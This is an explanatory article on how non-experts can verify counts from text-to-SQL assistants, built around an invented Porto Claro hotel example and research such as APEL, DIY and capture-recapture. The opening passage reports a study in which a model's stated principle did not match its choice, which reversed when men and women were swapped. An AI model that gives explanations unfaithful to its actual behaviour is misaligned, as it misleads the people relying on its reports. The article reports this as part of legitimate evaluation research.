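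But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one case, a car could carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

These rates don't carry over directly to SQL, because restating a short query should be much easier than explaining a diagnosis. The reasons for a medical judgement are hidden inside the model, whereas a query is written out in full. A model only has to read the query to describe it, and other people or programs can check the description against the text.

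In Xu and colleagues' tests, text-to-SQL models almost always correctly described the interpretation they had used, but they often failed to mention that there was another. A current model's account of a query therefore seems more likely to leave something out than to state something false. For example, a restated query about hotels may say neither "currently operating" nor "including closed hotels", leaving the user unsure whether closed hotels were included.

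A user who has only a model's restatement can paste the query into a new conversation, leave out her original question, and ask for a list of every table, every condition with its exact value, and what the query counts. A model that doesn't know what she wanted can't copy it into the description. The model needs little insight into its own workings to answer, because she is asking what the query does and the new conversation contains the whole query. She should also ask how the query handles repeated rows and blank cells, which a short summary would probably skip.

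She can check part of the result without understanding SQL. If the restatement mentions open hotels, she can search the query for "open" or "status". If neither word appears, she should ask which part of the query leaves out the closed hotels. The query may still exclude them, since a database can record that a hotel is open as `active = 1`. No line in the original Porto Claro query excludes closed hotels.

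## Test the query on a few rows where the answer is obvious

The user in Porto Claro can't read the query, and she can't count 240 hotels to check it. But she can easily count the hotels in a table with four rows:

| name | status |
|---|---|
| Sol | open |
| Sol | open |
| Mar | closed |
| Rio | open |

These hotels in Porto Claro are all invented, and the second Sol row repeats the first. If she wants the number of open hotels, the answer is two (Sol and Rio).

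Now suppose the system has three possible queries for her question. She couldn't choose between them by reading the SQL, but each gives a different result on the four rows:

| What the query counts | Result |
|---|---|
| All rows | 4 |
| Distinct names | 3 |
| Distinct names of open hotels | 2 |

Only the last result matches her answer. She has checked what the queries do instead of how they are written, which can reveal mistakes that are hard to notice in a restatement. A count of 4 is obviously wrong here, even though "Count the rows" may sound harmless.

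People who can read SQL use small tables too. *Writing Debug Tables*, a page from Stanford's CS145 database course, teaches students to check a model's query by following nine rows through it on paper. In its example, a model gives four pairs of listener and music genre as the query's result, but the students find only three. They need to know SQL because they work out the result by hand. The user in Porto Claro can have the database run the query and only has to supply the expected answer.

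### Trying it on a single query

Most assistants offer one query, not three. She can ask the assistant to put her test rows in front of it:

```sql
WITH properties (name, type, city, status) AS (
  VALUES
    ('Sol', 'hotel', 'Porto Claro', 'open'),
    ('Sol', 'hotel', 'Porto Claro', 'open'),
    ('Mar', 'hotel', 'Porto Claro', 'closed'),
    ('Rio', 'hotel', 'Porto Claro', 'open')
)
SELECT COUNT(*)
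FROM properties
WHERE type = 'hotel' AND city = 'Porto Claro';
```

In PostgreSQL, the first part makes `properties` stand for these four rows while the query runs, without changing the office's real table. The last three lines should match the query that gave her the 240, but the model may have changed something, so she should compare the two. That takes patience but no knowledge of SQL. As with any other number, she should also look for the result in the trace.

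The query returns 4, and she expected 2. To find out why, she can change one row at a time. If she deletes the second Sol, the count falls to 3, so the query was counting that hotel twice. If she then marks Rio as closed, the count stays at 3, so the query doesn't check whether a hotel is open.

Narechania, Fourney and colleagues (2021), in *DIY*, built a similar test into their software. DIY explains the query step by step and provides a small sample of the data, so the user can work out the answer herself and compare. In an exploratory study, they observed 12 people using DIY and report that it helped them assess answers and find errors. In the later repair test with 26 people, DIY did no better than direct editing. Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair*, note that experienced SQL users in that test found the example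 tables useful for discovering errors, while beginners tended to prefer the explanations.

The way DIY picks its sample may limit what beginners can discover. *Natural Language Query Processing and Debugging* (Ramos, Fourney and colleagues, 2022), a patent application by the same four inventors, lists the rules. If the query has a `WHERE` condition, the sample should contain at least one row that meets it and one that doesn't. If it has a `DISTINCT`, the sample should contain repeated values.

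These rules illustrate what the query does, so they don't help the user notice what it leaves out. The original Porto Claro query has no condition on `status` and no `DISTINCT`, so no rule requires the sample to include a closed hotel or a duplicate. The user can add both, but only if she thinks of them.

### Finding rows on which the queries disagree

APEL, a method from Zhong and colleagues, chooses the rows automatically. A model writes many candidate queries, and the software then looks for a small table on which they give different results. The user sees the question, the table and the possible results, and picks the result she thinks is right without seeing any of the queries.

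It works like this:

1. A language model writes 4,000 queries for the question, using 200 different prompts. The software discards those that don't run.
2. It groups queries that return the same results on 1,000 random databases, and keeps the 16 largest groups. Each group counts as one candidate, and its share of the queries is its prior probability.
3. It searches for a small table that would best separate the candidates.
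4. The user picks a result or "none of the above", and the software updates the probabilities.
5. If one candidate now has a probability above 0.9, the software stops. Otherwise it shows her another table, up to three in all.

To compare tables, APEL uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is which candidate is right:

H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of candidate s, and the sum runs over all candidates. Suppose the priors in Porto Claro are 0.5 for counting all rows, 0.3 for distinct open hotels and 0.2 for distinct names. The entropy is then 1.49 bits, whereas it would be zero if one candidate were certain.

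The expected information gain of a table is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the user's answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. For a user who never makes mistakes, some possible tables compare as follows:

| Rows in the table | All rows | Distinct names | Distinct open | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mar, Rio | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Sol, Sol | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
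| Sol, Sol, Mar | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.49 |
| Sol, Sol, Mar, Rio | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.49 |

A table with only Rio doesn't help, because every candidate query returns 1. With either of the last two tables, each candidate returns a different number, so a correct answer would leave only one candidate. When two tables are equally informative, APEL picks the smaller one, so it would leave out Rio.

There are too many possible tables to try them all, so APEL generates many large random ones and keeps the most informative. It then repeatedly removes a random 5% of the rows, trying a different 5% if the table becomes less informative. Finally, it chooses the most informative table it has found with at most 30 rows, or 15 where possible. The idea of dropping rows comes from a 2019 algorithm by Miao, Roy and Yang, which finds the smallest part of a database on which two queries disagree. *Data-aware candidate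 selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances* (Kikot, Shulgin and Xu, 2026) describes RATest, a Duke University teaching system that uses the algorithm to show students a few rows on which their query fails, without revealing the correct query.

Random values can make a table hard to read, so APEL copies its values from an existing database. It also tries to avoid rows that contradict common knowledge, such as one that puts the United States in Asia.

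### Updating after the user's choice

People make mistakes, so APEL doesn't simply delete every candidate that conflicts with an answer. It uses Bayes' theorem to make those candidates less likely:

p(s | r) = p(s) × p(r | s) / Σ p(s′) × p(r | s′)

Here r is the user's answer, and p(r | s) is the chance that she would give it if s were the right query. The sum in the denominator covers all candidates and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

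Suppose the user sees the four rows and picks 2. Assume she picks the right query's result with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1.

| Candidate | Prior | Chance of picking 2 | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rows | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Distinct open hotels | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Distinct names | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.31, and dividing each by 0.31 gives the last column. The query the model had rated most likely has dropped from 0.5 to 0.16, and the query for distinct open hotels is now the most likely.

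That is below the threshold of 0.9, so APEL would show her another table. If that table also separates all three candidates and she again picks the result for distinct open hotels, the probability of that query rises to 0.96 and APEL stops asking questions. If she picks the result for all rows instead, her two answers cancel out, and counting all rows is again the most likely candidate, at 0.61 against 0.36 for distinct open hotels.

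This calculation assumes that her mistakes are independent. But someone who overlooks a word in the question may overlook it again on the next table, and APEL would count the repeated mistake as confirmation. Asking several people reduces that risk.

### How well students did

Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had never used SQL and weren't studying computer science. The students watched a 12-minute video and then worked through questions from the Spider benchmark in sets of 30. Each set took one to two hours, and students could earn a bonus for accuracy. Together they covered 240 questions, and most questions went to two or three students. The test databases averaged about eight rows, and each student saw about two databases per question.

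The students picked the right result 72% of the time. To combine their answers, the team estimated how reliable each student was from how often they agreed with the others and with the model, without using the correct answers. The table shows how often each method arrived at a correct query:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 78% | 65% | 43% | 36% | 59% |
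| Model and one student | 75% | 71% | 65% | 49% | 67% |
| Model and all students | 83% | 80% | 73% | 47% | 75% |
| Original expert labels | 93% | 78% | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| Correct query among the candidates | 91% | 91% | 92% | 69% | 88% |

Using all the students' answers, the method was right for 75% of the questions, compared with 59% for the model alone. The database experts who wrote Spider's original queries were about as accurate, with 61 of their queries needing correction. They had a harder job, though, because they wrote their queries without a model's suggestions. Two of the researchers used APEL to establish the correct answers, which might favour the method slightly, although Spider's corresponding author agreed with their corrections.

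A user checking her own question is like the single student, whose answers raised accuracy from 59% to 67% but lowered it from 78% to 75% on easy questions. That drop is small and could be chance, but it is a reason for caution with simple counts, because the model is often right about those already and a careless answer can replace a correct query with a wrong one. The single-student figures also come from a cruder version that discards every query that conflicts with an answer, so one mistake can permanently remove the correct query.

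Some of the mistakes in Spider's reference queries would be hard to find by reading the queries. One question asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A plausible query lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then keeps the names on both lists. If Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, the query returns "Alice", although neither student has both. The mistake is easy to see when the table contains only these two students.

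Another question is how many countries have a republic as their form of government. The faulty query counts only countries where the column contains exactly "Republic", so it misses every "Federal Republic". In the Porto Claro example, the condition on the city misses "Pto. Claro" in the same way.

Zhong and colleagues relate their work to scalable oversight, where people supervise AI output that takes a lot of work to verify, such as a summary of a whole book. They ask people simple, informative questions, so that people can supervise complex output without understanding it directly. This works for programs because a program can run on a small input. It is less clear what the equivalent of four rows would be for a book summary. The team also tried the method on regular expressions (patterns for matching text), and accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but that test used a simulated person who never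 made mistakes. They say they are not close to expert-level labelling for arbitrary programming languages.

### Replacing the user with a model

The study used Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. A current model would make fewer mistakes and include the right query among its candidates more often. This should make the user's choice easier, but it also leaves her less to correct, so the 16-point gain from the students' answers is a poor guide to what a user would gain today.

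Much of the later work on text-to-SQL keeps the small tables but has a model answer the question instead of a person. Kikot and colleagues take their test tables from the real database. In one example, two queries count bank accounts in a Czech region and differ by one letter, with one searching for "East Bohemia" and the other for "east Bohemia". The software extracts the row for one account and the row for its district, which gives the region as "east Bohemia". A language model reads the question and these two rows and answers 1. Only the second query also returns 1, so the software chooses it.

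Real rows follow the database's unwritten rules, such as every patient having a name. An invented table might break one of these rules and make a correct query look wrong. On questions from BIRD, the method did better than the alternatives when there were only two or three candidate queries, too few for the software to rely on a majority vote.

The model sometimes misread even these tiny tables. In one test, it had to name the female account holders with both a credit card and a loan. The tables listed two women, only one of whom had a card, but the model named both in 23% or 35% of runs, depending on how the software formatted the tables. The team therefore asks the model three times and takes the most common answer, but still considers these misreadings the method's bottleneck.

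*DPC* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to create a small table on which two candidate SQL queries give different results. Another model writes a Python program to answer the question from that table, and the method selects the query whose result is closest to the program's. This improved accuracy by up to 2.2 percentage points over strong alternatives such as taking the most common answer. The method compares only the two most common results, so it can't select a correct query whose result is less common.

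A model that misinterpreted the question when writing the SQL may misinterpret it again when checking the test table. Whether to include closed hotels also depends on what the user wants. Her own answer supplies that information and more model calls can't, so it makes sense to involve her in questions like this one.

Programmers have tested the approach in their own work with a tool called TiCoder, which shows them an input and a possible output for code a model has written. They then say whether the output is right. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a request to find the elements that two lists share. By rejecting one of the proposed outputs, the programmer makes clear that a repeated element should appear only once. The user makes the same decision when choosing how to count the two Sol rows.

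*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) reports a study with 15 professional developers. Those using TiCoder judged the model's code correctly about twice as often and needed less mental effort, with no significant change in the time they took. The participants could read code, so the result may not carry over to people who can't.

General questions may sometimes be easier to answer than questions about concrete examples. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) presents Socrates, a tool that has people choose between general descriptions of what a program should do, and reports that they answered more accurately than when they labelled individual inputs. For Porto Claro, the question might be "If a hotel appears twice, should it count once or twice?", which the user could answer without studying a table.

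### When every candidate makes the same mistake

After the test in Porto Claro, the query for distinct open hotels had a probability of 0.77. On the office's full table, that query returns 210, while the two less likely queries return 240 and 228. The true count is 235, so the most likely query is the furthest off, even though the user answered correctly. All three queries miss the 25 hotels listed under "Pto. Claro". The probability of 0.77 only compares the three queries with each other and doesn't allow for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

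In the study with students, 12% of the questions had no correct candidate. The "none of the above" option can reveal this, but only if the table contains a row that all the candidates handle wrongly. Nothing in APEL's method favors adding such a row. A hotel in "Pto. Claro", for example, wouldn't change any candidate's result, so adding it wouldn't increase the expected information gain. In the East Bohemia example, the software found the right spelling because one of the two queries already used it.

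A user who writes her own test rows doesn't have this restriction. She could add a hotel called Lua in "Pto. Claro", and the winning query would return 2 instead of 3. But she would have to know about the abbreviation or ask a colleague at the tourist office how staff write the city's name.

Deliberately choosing a few real rows makes a better test than drawing them at random. Li and colleagues point out that a random sample probably lacks the unusual rows on which two queries give different results. Four rows drawn at random from the 240 have about a 27% chance of including a closed hotel, and about a 1 in 400 chance of including both entries for the same hotel.

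### When the right answer isn't obvious

Even with the right rows, the user may not know how to count them. In the APEL study, a video showed students two singers with the same name but different social security numbers and told them to count two people. But in the tourist office's table, a duplicate has its own `property_id`. A user who sees two different numbers next to "Sol" might follow the same rule, count three open hotels and answer 3. A query that counts distinct names but includes closed hotels also returns 3, so her answer would support that query. An address column would help her recognise the duplicate.

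The answer 3 is also ambiguous because a query that counts all open rows, including the repeated one, returns 3 too. Adding a second closed hotel to the table fixes this, because the four queries then return 5 for all rows, 4 for distinct names, 3 for open rows and 2 for distinct open hotels.

Some questions have no obvious answer on any table. One question in the study was how many friends Kyle has, but the table had two students named Kyle, and some participants spent a long time guessing what to do. An aparthotel among the test rows could leave the user in Porto Claro guessing too, but it would at least show her that she has a decision to make.

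### The effort for the user and the computer

Several of the students told the researchers the work was boring and they wouldn't want to do it again. Each new table took time to understand, and some questions needed arithmetic, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456. APEL measures the difficulty of a table only by its number of rows, so it treats a hard sum and an easy count as equally difficult if their tables are the same length. Someone checking one number for her own report has more reason to pay attention than a student with 30 questions to answer, but she may still give up if she has to answer three questions like these for every count.

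*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) notes that supplying an expected output probably takes people more mental effort than answering a closed question. The difference is small for a count of four rows, but choosing from a few ready-made results would be much easier than writing out a list of hotels sorted by number of beds.

APEL also needed a lot of computing time. Finding one test database could take several minutes, and preparing all of them for the 240 questions took around 100 hours of processor time, which the researchers had to do before the students arrived. A user who gets her hotel count within seconds is unlikely to wait several minutes for a test.

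If the tourist office often answers questions about hotels, it can save the test rows and their correct answers. TiCoder's users saved the tests they had approved so that later versions of the code had to pass them too. The office could start with the two Sol rows, Mar, Rio and a second closed hotel. When someone notices "Pto. Claro", the office can add Lua, and every new query for open hotels will have to return 3 on these rows.

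## Inspect the rows that were counted and look for missing ones

Invented test rows show how a query treats the cases the user thought of. The 240 real rows behind the Porto Claro count can show her cases she would never have thought of. She can work through them in this order:

1. Ask for the list behind the count.
2. Sort it by name to find duplicates.
3. Check a random sample for entries that don't belong.
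4. Break the total down by district.
5. Compare the list with one from another source.

Steps 1 to 3 find rows that the query should have left out. Steps 4 and 5 can also reveal hotels that it missed.

### Get the list and sort it

She will probably have to ask for the list of rows. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends explaining queries to non-technical users with notes on each clause and reasons for each step, but these describe the query without showing the rows.

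The assistant should keep the tables and conditions as they were and change only what the query returns. Suppose the office's table also has columns for the address and the district:

```sql
SELECT property_id, name, address, district, status
FROM properties
WHERE type = 'hotel' AND city = 'Porto Claro'
ORDER BY name;
```

The list should have 240 rows. If it has 100, the tool has probably cut it short, and if it has some other number, the model may have changed a condition. She should open the list in a spreadsheet instead of asking the model to summarise it, since the summary could introduce new mistakes.

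It helps to include columns that the query doesn't use, such as `status`. If she sorts by `status`, the 18 closed hotels appear together, so she can notice them even if she hadn't thought to look for them.

Sorting by name puts each of the 12 duplicates next to the row it duplicates. The address then shows whether the two rows describe one hotel or two hotels with the same name. This works because the office spelled the name the same way in both rows. "Hotel Miramar" and "Miramar Hotel" would end up far apart, so sorting by address as well can help find such pairs.

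### Check a random sample

Some errors don't show up in any column. If the office had never recorded closures, the user would have to look up each hotel's website or phone it to find out whether it had closed. She won't want to do that for all 240 hotels, but she could do it for 20.

The sample has to be random. If she asks for "20 of the hotels", she may get the first 20 rows, which could all be old entries or names starting with A. In PostgreSQL, ending the query with `ORDER BY random() LIMIT 20` returns 20 random rows.

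With 18 closed hotels among the 240 rows, the chance that the first row she draws is an open one is 222/240. If it is, the chance for the next row is 221/239, and so on. The chance that a sample of 20 misses all the closed hotels is

(222/240) × (221/239) × … × (203/221) ≈ 0.20

Larger samples do much better. The table also shows why she should look for duplicates by sorting, since a sample reveals a duplicate only if it contains both rows:

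| Rows checked | Chance of missing every closed hotel | Chance of drawing both rows of a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 2% |
| 20 | 20% | 8% |
| 30 | 8% | 17% |
| 50 | 1% | 41% |

A sample is better for showing that a problem exists than for measuring it. In a sample of 50, she would expect to find about four closed hotels, which suggests 19 in the whole list. But she could easily find one or seven, which would suggest 5 or 34. If she finds even one, it makes sense to ask how the office records closures and then fix the query.

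Finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove that the list has none. If 12 entries in the list were wrong, a sample of 50 would still miss all of them about 6% of the time.

### Do examples help people judge a count?

*Answering Count Queries with Explanatory Evidence* (Ghosh, Razniewski and Weikum, 2022) tested whether people judge a count better when they see some of the things it counts. The system, CoQEx, takes its counts from web pages. It can add example items, related counts (such as 27 major regional languages beside a total of 700 languages) or the passage where it found the number.

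They showed 500 people five right counts and five wrong ones in different formats:

| What people saw | Right counts judged right | Wrong counts judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 73% | 28% |
| Number and examples | 63% | 45% |
| Number and related counts | 78% | 40% |
| Number and passage | 75% | 53% |
| Everything | 88% | 45% |

The examples mostly made people more suspicious, so they rejected more right counts as well as more wrong ones. When people saw only the number, they accepted right counts one percentage point more often than wrong ones. The difference was 8 points with examples, 18 with related counts and 28 with the passage.

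In a separate survey of 120 people, 73% preferred an answer with examples and 3% preferred the number alone. People liked the examples much more than they benefited from them.

Poor examples may be part of the reason. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' tests, the first example was right for only 12% of the questions, and a wrong example can make a correct count look doubtful. The rows in the Porto Claro list are the ones the database counted, so they should be better evidence. But the study used only ten counts, and it doesn't show how people would do with database rows.

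The result for related counts is another reason for the reply to mention the 35 aparthotels.

### Why the list can't show what is missing

Suppose the user checks all 240 rows and makes no mistakes. She removes the duplicates and closed hotels and ends up with 210, which is 25 too few.

She can't discover this by sampling the list, however large the sample, because the query never returned the 25 hotels under "Pto. Claro". By checking the list, she can learn what share of the counted rows belong there (210 of 240, or 88%), but not what share of the city's open hotels the query found (210 of 235, or 89%).

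To estimate that second share, she has to start from the hotels and look for them in the list. Díez, Cebrecos and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Retail Food Environment in Madrid*, did this with food shops. Trained observers walked every street in 42 small areas of Madrid and recorded 106 shops. The city's register had 128 for the same areas. By comparing addresses, the team found 101 of the 106 in the register, which was therefore missing five. The register also had 27 entries that the observers hadn't found on the street.

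The user could do something similar by walking a few streets in Porto Claro, writing down the hotels and looking for each one in her list.

### Break the total down

If she would rather stay at her desk, she can ask for the number of hotels in each district. The total of 240 looked plausible, but a smaller number for an area she knows may not. Suppose one employee entered most of the hotels near the station and always wrote "Pto. Claro". The breakdown might look like this:

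| District | Hotels counted |
|---|---|
| Old town | 98 |
| Harbour | 74 |
| Beach | 62 |
| Station | 6 |

Anyone who has arrived by train and seen a street full of hotels would doubt the count of 6. But if the abbreviation were spread evenly over the city, each district's count would be only about a tenth too low, and none would look wrong.

A more direct approach is to remove one condition and break the total down by the column it used:

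```sql
SELECT city, COUNT(*)
FROM properties
WHERE type = 'hotel'
GROUP BY city
ORDER BY city;
```

This counts the hotels for each spelling in the `city` column. The result shows 240 for "Porto Claro" and, nearby, 25 for "Pto. Claro". If she restores the city filter and counts by `type` instead, she finds the 35 aparthotels.

This is probably the quickest way to find rows that a filter has wrongly removed, and she doesn't have to know about the abbreviation first. It won't help with a hotel that the office filed under a neighbouring village, because that line of the result would look normal. It also won't find a hotel that isn't in the table.

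### Compare the list with an outside source

She can look for other hotels on a booking website, but its total is a poor check on hers. *Report on methods for analysing hotel price data and computing various indices* (Cierpial-Wolan, Zadorożny and colleagues, 2025) describes listings collected from Booking.com for official statistics. They included 11,573 places to stay in Poland in October 2023 but only 6,886 that July. The report attributes the lower July figure to fully booked places dropping out of the results in the high season. Also, some places with "hotel" in their name were guesthouses or holiday flats by official definitions.

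An official total can also mislead if it covers different things from the count being checked. *Hotels; capacity, type of accommodation, beds, star rating*, a table from the Dutch statistics office CBS, lists 3,830 hotels in the Netherlands for December 2024, of which 3,580 were open. Someone who compared a count of open hotels with the larger figure would wrongly think that 250 were missing.

Comparing individual names is more useful than comparing totals, but a name on only one list isn't always an omission from the other. *The evaluation of (big) data integration methods in tourism* (Cierpiał-Wolan and Stateva, 2023) matched entries on booking sites against the official accommodation lists of Poland and Bulgaria. In the best test, about 41% of the Booking.com entries had no counterpart on the Polish list, yet the whole project added only 1.1% to that list. This is probably because the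 Polish list covers only places with at least ten beds, and many holiday flats are smaller.

### Estimate how many are missing

Two incomplete lists can also give an estimate of how many hotels are on neither. Suppose the fire service publishes the names of the hotels it inspected this year, including 94 open ones in Porto Claro. After removing duplicates and closed hotels, the user has 210 hotels on her own list, including 84 of the fire service's 94.

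Her list therefore contains 84/94, or 89%, of the hotels that the fire service visited. If it contains the same share of all N open hotels in the city, then 210/N = 84/94, and

N = 210 × 94 / 84 = 235

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many animals live in an area. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) explains how official statisticians use it to measure how much of a population a list covers.

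A table shows where the 25 missing hotels are:

| | Inspected by the fire service | Not inspected |
|---|---|---|
| On her list | 84 | 126 |
| Not on her list | 10 | ? |

Among the inspected hotels, 84 are on her list for every 10 that aren't. If the same ratio holds for the uninspected hotels, of which 126 are on her list, another 126 × 10 / 84 = 15 are missing from it. That brings the estimate to 25 missing hotels, of which she can name ten.

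The ten names are more useful to her than the estimate because she can look up each one in the full table. Looking up the first would probably lead her to "Pto. Claro", and from there to all 25.

The estimate is rough because the fire service could by chance have visited a few more or fewer of the hotels on her list. An overlap of 80 would give a total of 247, and an overlap of 88 would give 224. So she can use the method to show that her list of 210 is incomplete, but not to decide whether the right total is 235 or the original 240.

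### When the estimate goes wrong

Dasylva and colleagues give the standard assumptions. Both lists must cover the same population, which must not change between the two, and neither may contain duplicates or entries that don't belong. Hotels must be matched between the lists without error. One list must not influence which hotels get onto the other, and on at least one of the lists, every hotel must have the same chance of appearing.

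Small violations change the result considerably:

| What goes wrong | Calculation | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 210 × 94 / 84 | 235 |
| She forgets to remove duplicates and closed hotels | 240 × 94 / 84 | 269 |
| She overlooks six matches because the names differ | 210 × 94 / 78 | 253 |
| She wrongly matches six different hotels | 210 × 94 / 90 | 219 |
| The fire service chose its hotels from her list | 210 × 94 / 94 | 210 |

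Matching is difficult, and the choice of rule can change the estimate a lot. Of the 106 shops that observers counted in areas of Madrid, Díez and colleagues found 101 in the register when they compared only addresses, but 58 when the names also had to agree. They didn't estimate a total from the overlap, but the formula would give 134 shops with the first rule and 234 with the second. Even 134 is too high, because the register contained entries that nobody could find on the street.

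Software can help compare long lists. Cierpiał-Wolan and Stateva had the most success with Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one text into another. It classified 89% of the pairs correctly, against 76% for a method that compared the meaning of the texts. The weakest matches from that second method paired places that shared little more than part of a postcode or the word "hotel". For 94 names, the user can check the doubtful pairs herself.

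Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. A large hotel on the main square is likely to be on every list, while a small one in a side street may be on none, so the overlap is too big and the estimate too low. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) notes that lists in health and population studies often depend on each other in this way. One list can also be compiled partly from another. *Method of processing and analysing web scraped tourism data* (2023) names booking platforms as one source for Poland's official list, so comparing that list with a booking site would make the official list look more complete than it is.

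The user can't detect this from her own numbers. Suppose that being on one list triples a hotel's odds of being on the other. The unknown number in the table is then 45 instead of 15, and the city has 265 open hotels instead of 235. The other three numbers are still 84, 126 and 10, so they fit both totals equally well. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) makes this point generally and recommends giving no estimate if no suitable assumption can be found.

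In Porto Claro, she would have to ask how the fire service chose its hotels. If it drew them at random from building records, the estimate is reasonable. If it gave priority to large hotels, 235 is probably too low.

### Use more than two lists

*Estimating the Impact of Unknown Unknowns on Aggregate Query Results* (Chung, Mortensen and colleagues, 2015) applies the same idea to data merged from many sources. If most items appear in only one source, there are probably many more that no source lists. If nearly every item appears in several sources, the data are probably almost complete.

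Let n be the number of entries in all the lists together, c the number of different items and f₁ the number of items that appear exactly once. In its simplest form, the estimate is

N ≈ c / (1 − f₁/n)

Suppose five lists are compiled independently, and each names 100 of Porto Claro's 235 open hotels. Together they would name about 220 different hotels, 54 of them only once. The estimate is 220 / (1 − 54/500), or about 247. That is 12 too high, because the formula treats the entries as independent draws, but a single list never names the same hotel twice. Chung and colleagues saw similar overestimates in simulations with few sources.

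They found that five sources are often enough if they are independent and contribute about equally. The method does badly when one source dominates. In one experiment, they asked online workers for the economic output of US states, and one worker supplied almost all the early answers. Most of these states had appeared only once, so the method's estimates were far too high until other workers reported the same states.

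Missing items distort a sum more than a count. To correct the number of hotels, the user only needs to know how many are missing, but to correct the number of beds, she also needs to know how many beds the missing hotels have. Chung and colleagues had workers name US technology companies and their staff numbers. Assuming that each missing company had the average staff of the known ones gave a total that was far too high, because people name large companies like Google first and the missing ones tend to be small. A method that made separate estimates for companies of different sizes came within 2.5% of a published figure of 3.95 million employees.

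### Ask why a hotel was counted or left out

The user now has ten names from the fire service that aren't on her list, and she wants to know why. Researchers have built systems that answer such questions in plain language.

Deutch and colleagues began with the items a query returns, using provenance to add the reason to each answer. When asked for authors from Tel Aviv University (TAU) who published in VLDB, a database conference, their system returns "Tova M. from TAU published 11 papers in VLDB" instead of only a name. It records which word of the question led to which part of the query, then replaces the words with values from the rows.

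In a study with 22 non-experts, all ratings of the explanations for relevance, clarity and detail were between 3 and 5 out of 5. The study didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone notice a mistake. The system also doesn't handle counts, because a count can depend on too many rows to show. Deutch and colleagues left that problem for later work. An explanation modelled on the question might not reveal the error. For a closed hotel, it might be "Grand Hotel Claro is a hotel in Porto Claro", which is true but doesn't mention that the hotel has closed.

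A companion system from 2020 explains absences. Deutch, Frost and colleagues, in *Explaining Missing Query Results in Natural Language*, use a request for authors who published papers in database conferences after 2005. The user expects to see certain people and asks why they aren't there. The system finds the last step of the query that removed the person and highlights the matching words in the request:

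- Marge's only paper is from 2001, so it highlights "after 2005".
- Bart is in the table of authors but has no papers, so a join removed him. It highlights "published".
- Krusty isn't in the database at all. It falls back on the word for the table of authors.

The user might ask why Hotel Lua is missing from the rows counted for Porto Claro. The system would highlight "in Porto Claro", because the condition on the city removed the hotel. She knows the hotel is in Porto Claro, so she would suspect that the office had recorded its city differently.

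The answer about Krusty is less helpful. Highlighting the word "authors" suggests that Krusty isn't an author, but the system found only that the database has no record of him. The paper reports no test with users, so it is unclear how many would notice the difference.

*SPARTA* (2026) uses a similar technique to help a language model repair its own queries. When a query returns nothing, the software removes conditions one at a time until some rows appear. It then finds which condition had blocked one of those rows and prompts the model to rewrite only that part. The process runs only when the result is empty, so a count of 240 wouldn't trigger it.

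The user can get much of the same information by searching for the hotel's name without any other condition:

```sql
SELECT name, type, city, status
FROM properties
WHERE name LIKE '%Lua%';
```

What she should do next depends on the result:

| What the search returns | Why the hotel wasn't counted | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| A hotel in "Pto. Claro" | The condition on the city is too narrow | Have the query corrected |
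| An aparthotel in "Porto Claro" | The query uses a narrower meaning of "hotel" | Decide whether she wants aparthotels |
| Nothing | The office may never have entered it | Search by address, then tell the office |

An empty result may just mean that the hotel changed its name. But if the address isn't in the database either, changing the query won't add that hotel to the count.

Once the query is corrected, she can compare the lists again. If all 94 of the fire service's hotels are now among the 235, she has no sign that the table itself is incomplete. If only 91 are, the estimated total is 235 × 94 / 91, or about 243. The database would then be missing about eight open hotels, so 235 would correctly count the hotels the office has on record but undercount those in the city.

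## Use a confidence score to decide whether to rely on the answer

Comparing the number with the fire service's list takes the user an afternoon, which she often won't have. Some assistants show neither the query nor the rows, so she couldn't check the number even if she had the time. The remaining option is for the system to estimate its own chance of error and, depending on the estimate, show the answer, show it with a warning, or withhold it.

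### What makes a score useful

Suppose the tourist office tries an assistant on five questions with known answers. The assistant gives each reply a confidence score between 0 and 1:

| Question | Score | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels in Monte Alvo | 0.9 | Right |
| Guesthouses in Porto Claro | 0.8 | Right |
| Hotels in Porto Claro | 0.7 | Wrong |
| Hostels in Pico Claro | 0.6 | Right |
| Closed hotels in the region | 0.3 | Wrong |

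AUROC measures how well the scores separate right replies from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right reply has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Three right replies and two wrong ones make six pairs. The right reply scores higher in five of them, and in the sixth it scores 0.6 while the wrong reply scores 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.0.

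Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. If the office withholds every reply with a confidence score below 0.75, coverage is 40% and both remaining replies are right. With a threshold of 0.5, coverage rises to 80%, but one of the four replies is wrong.

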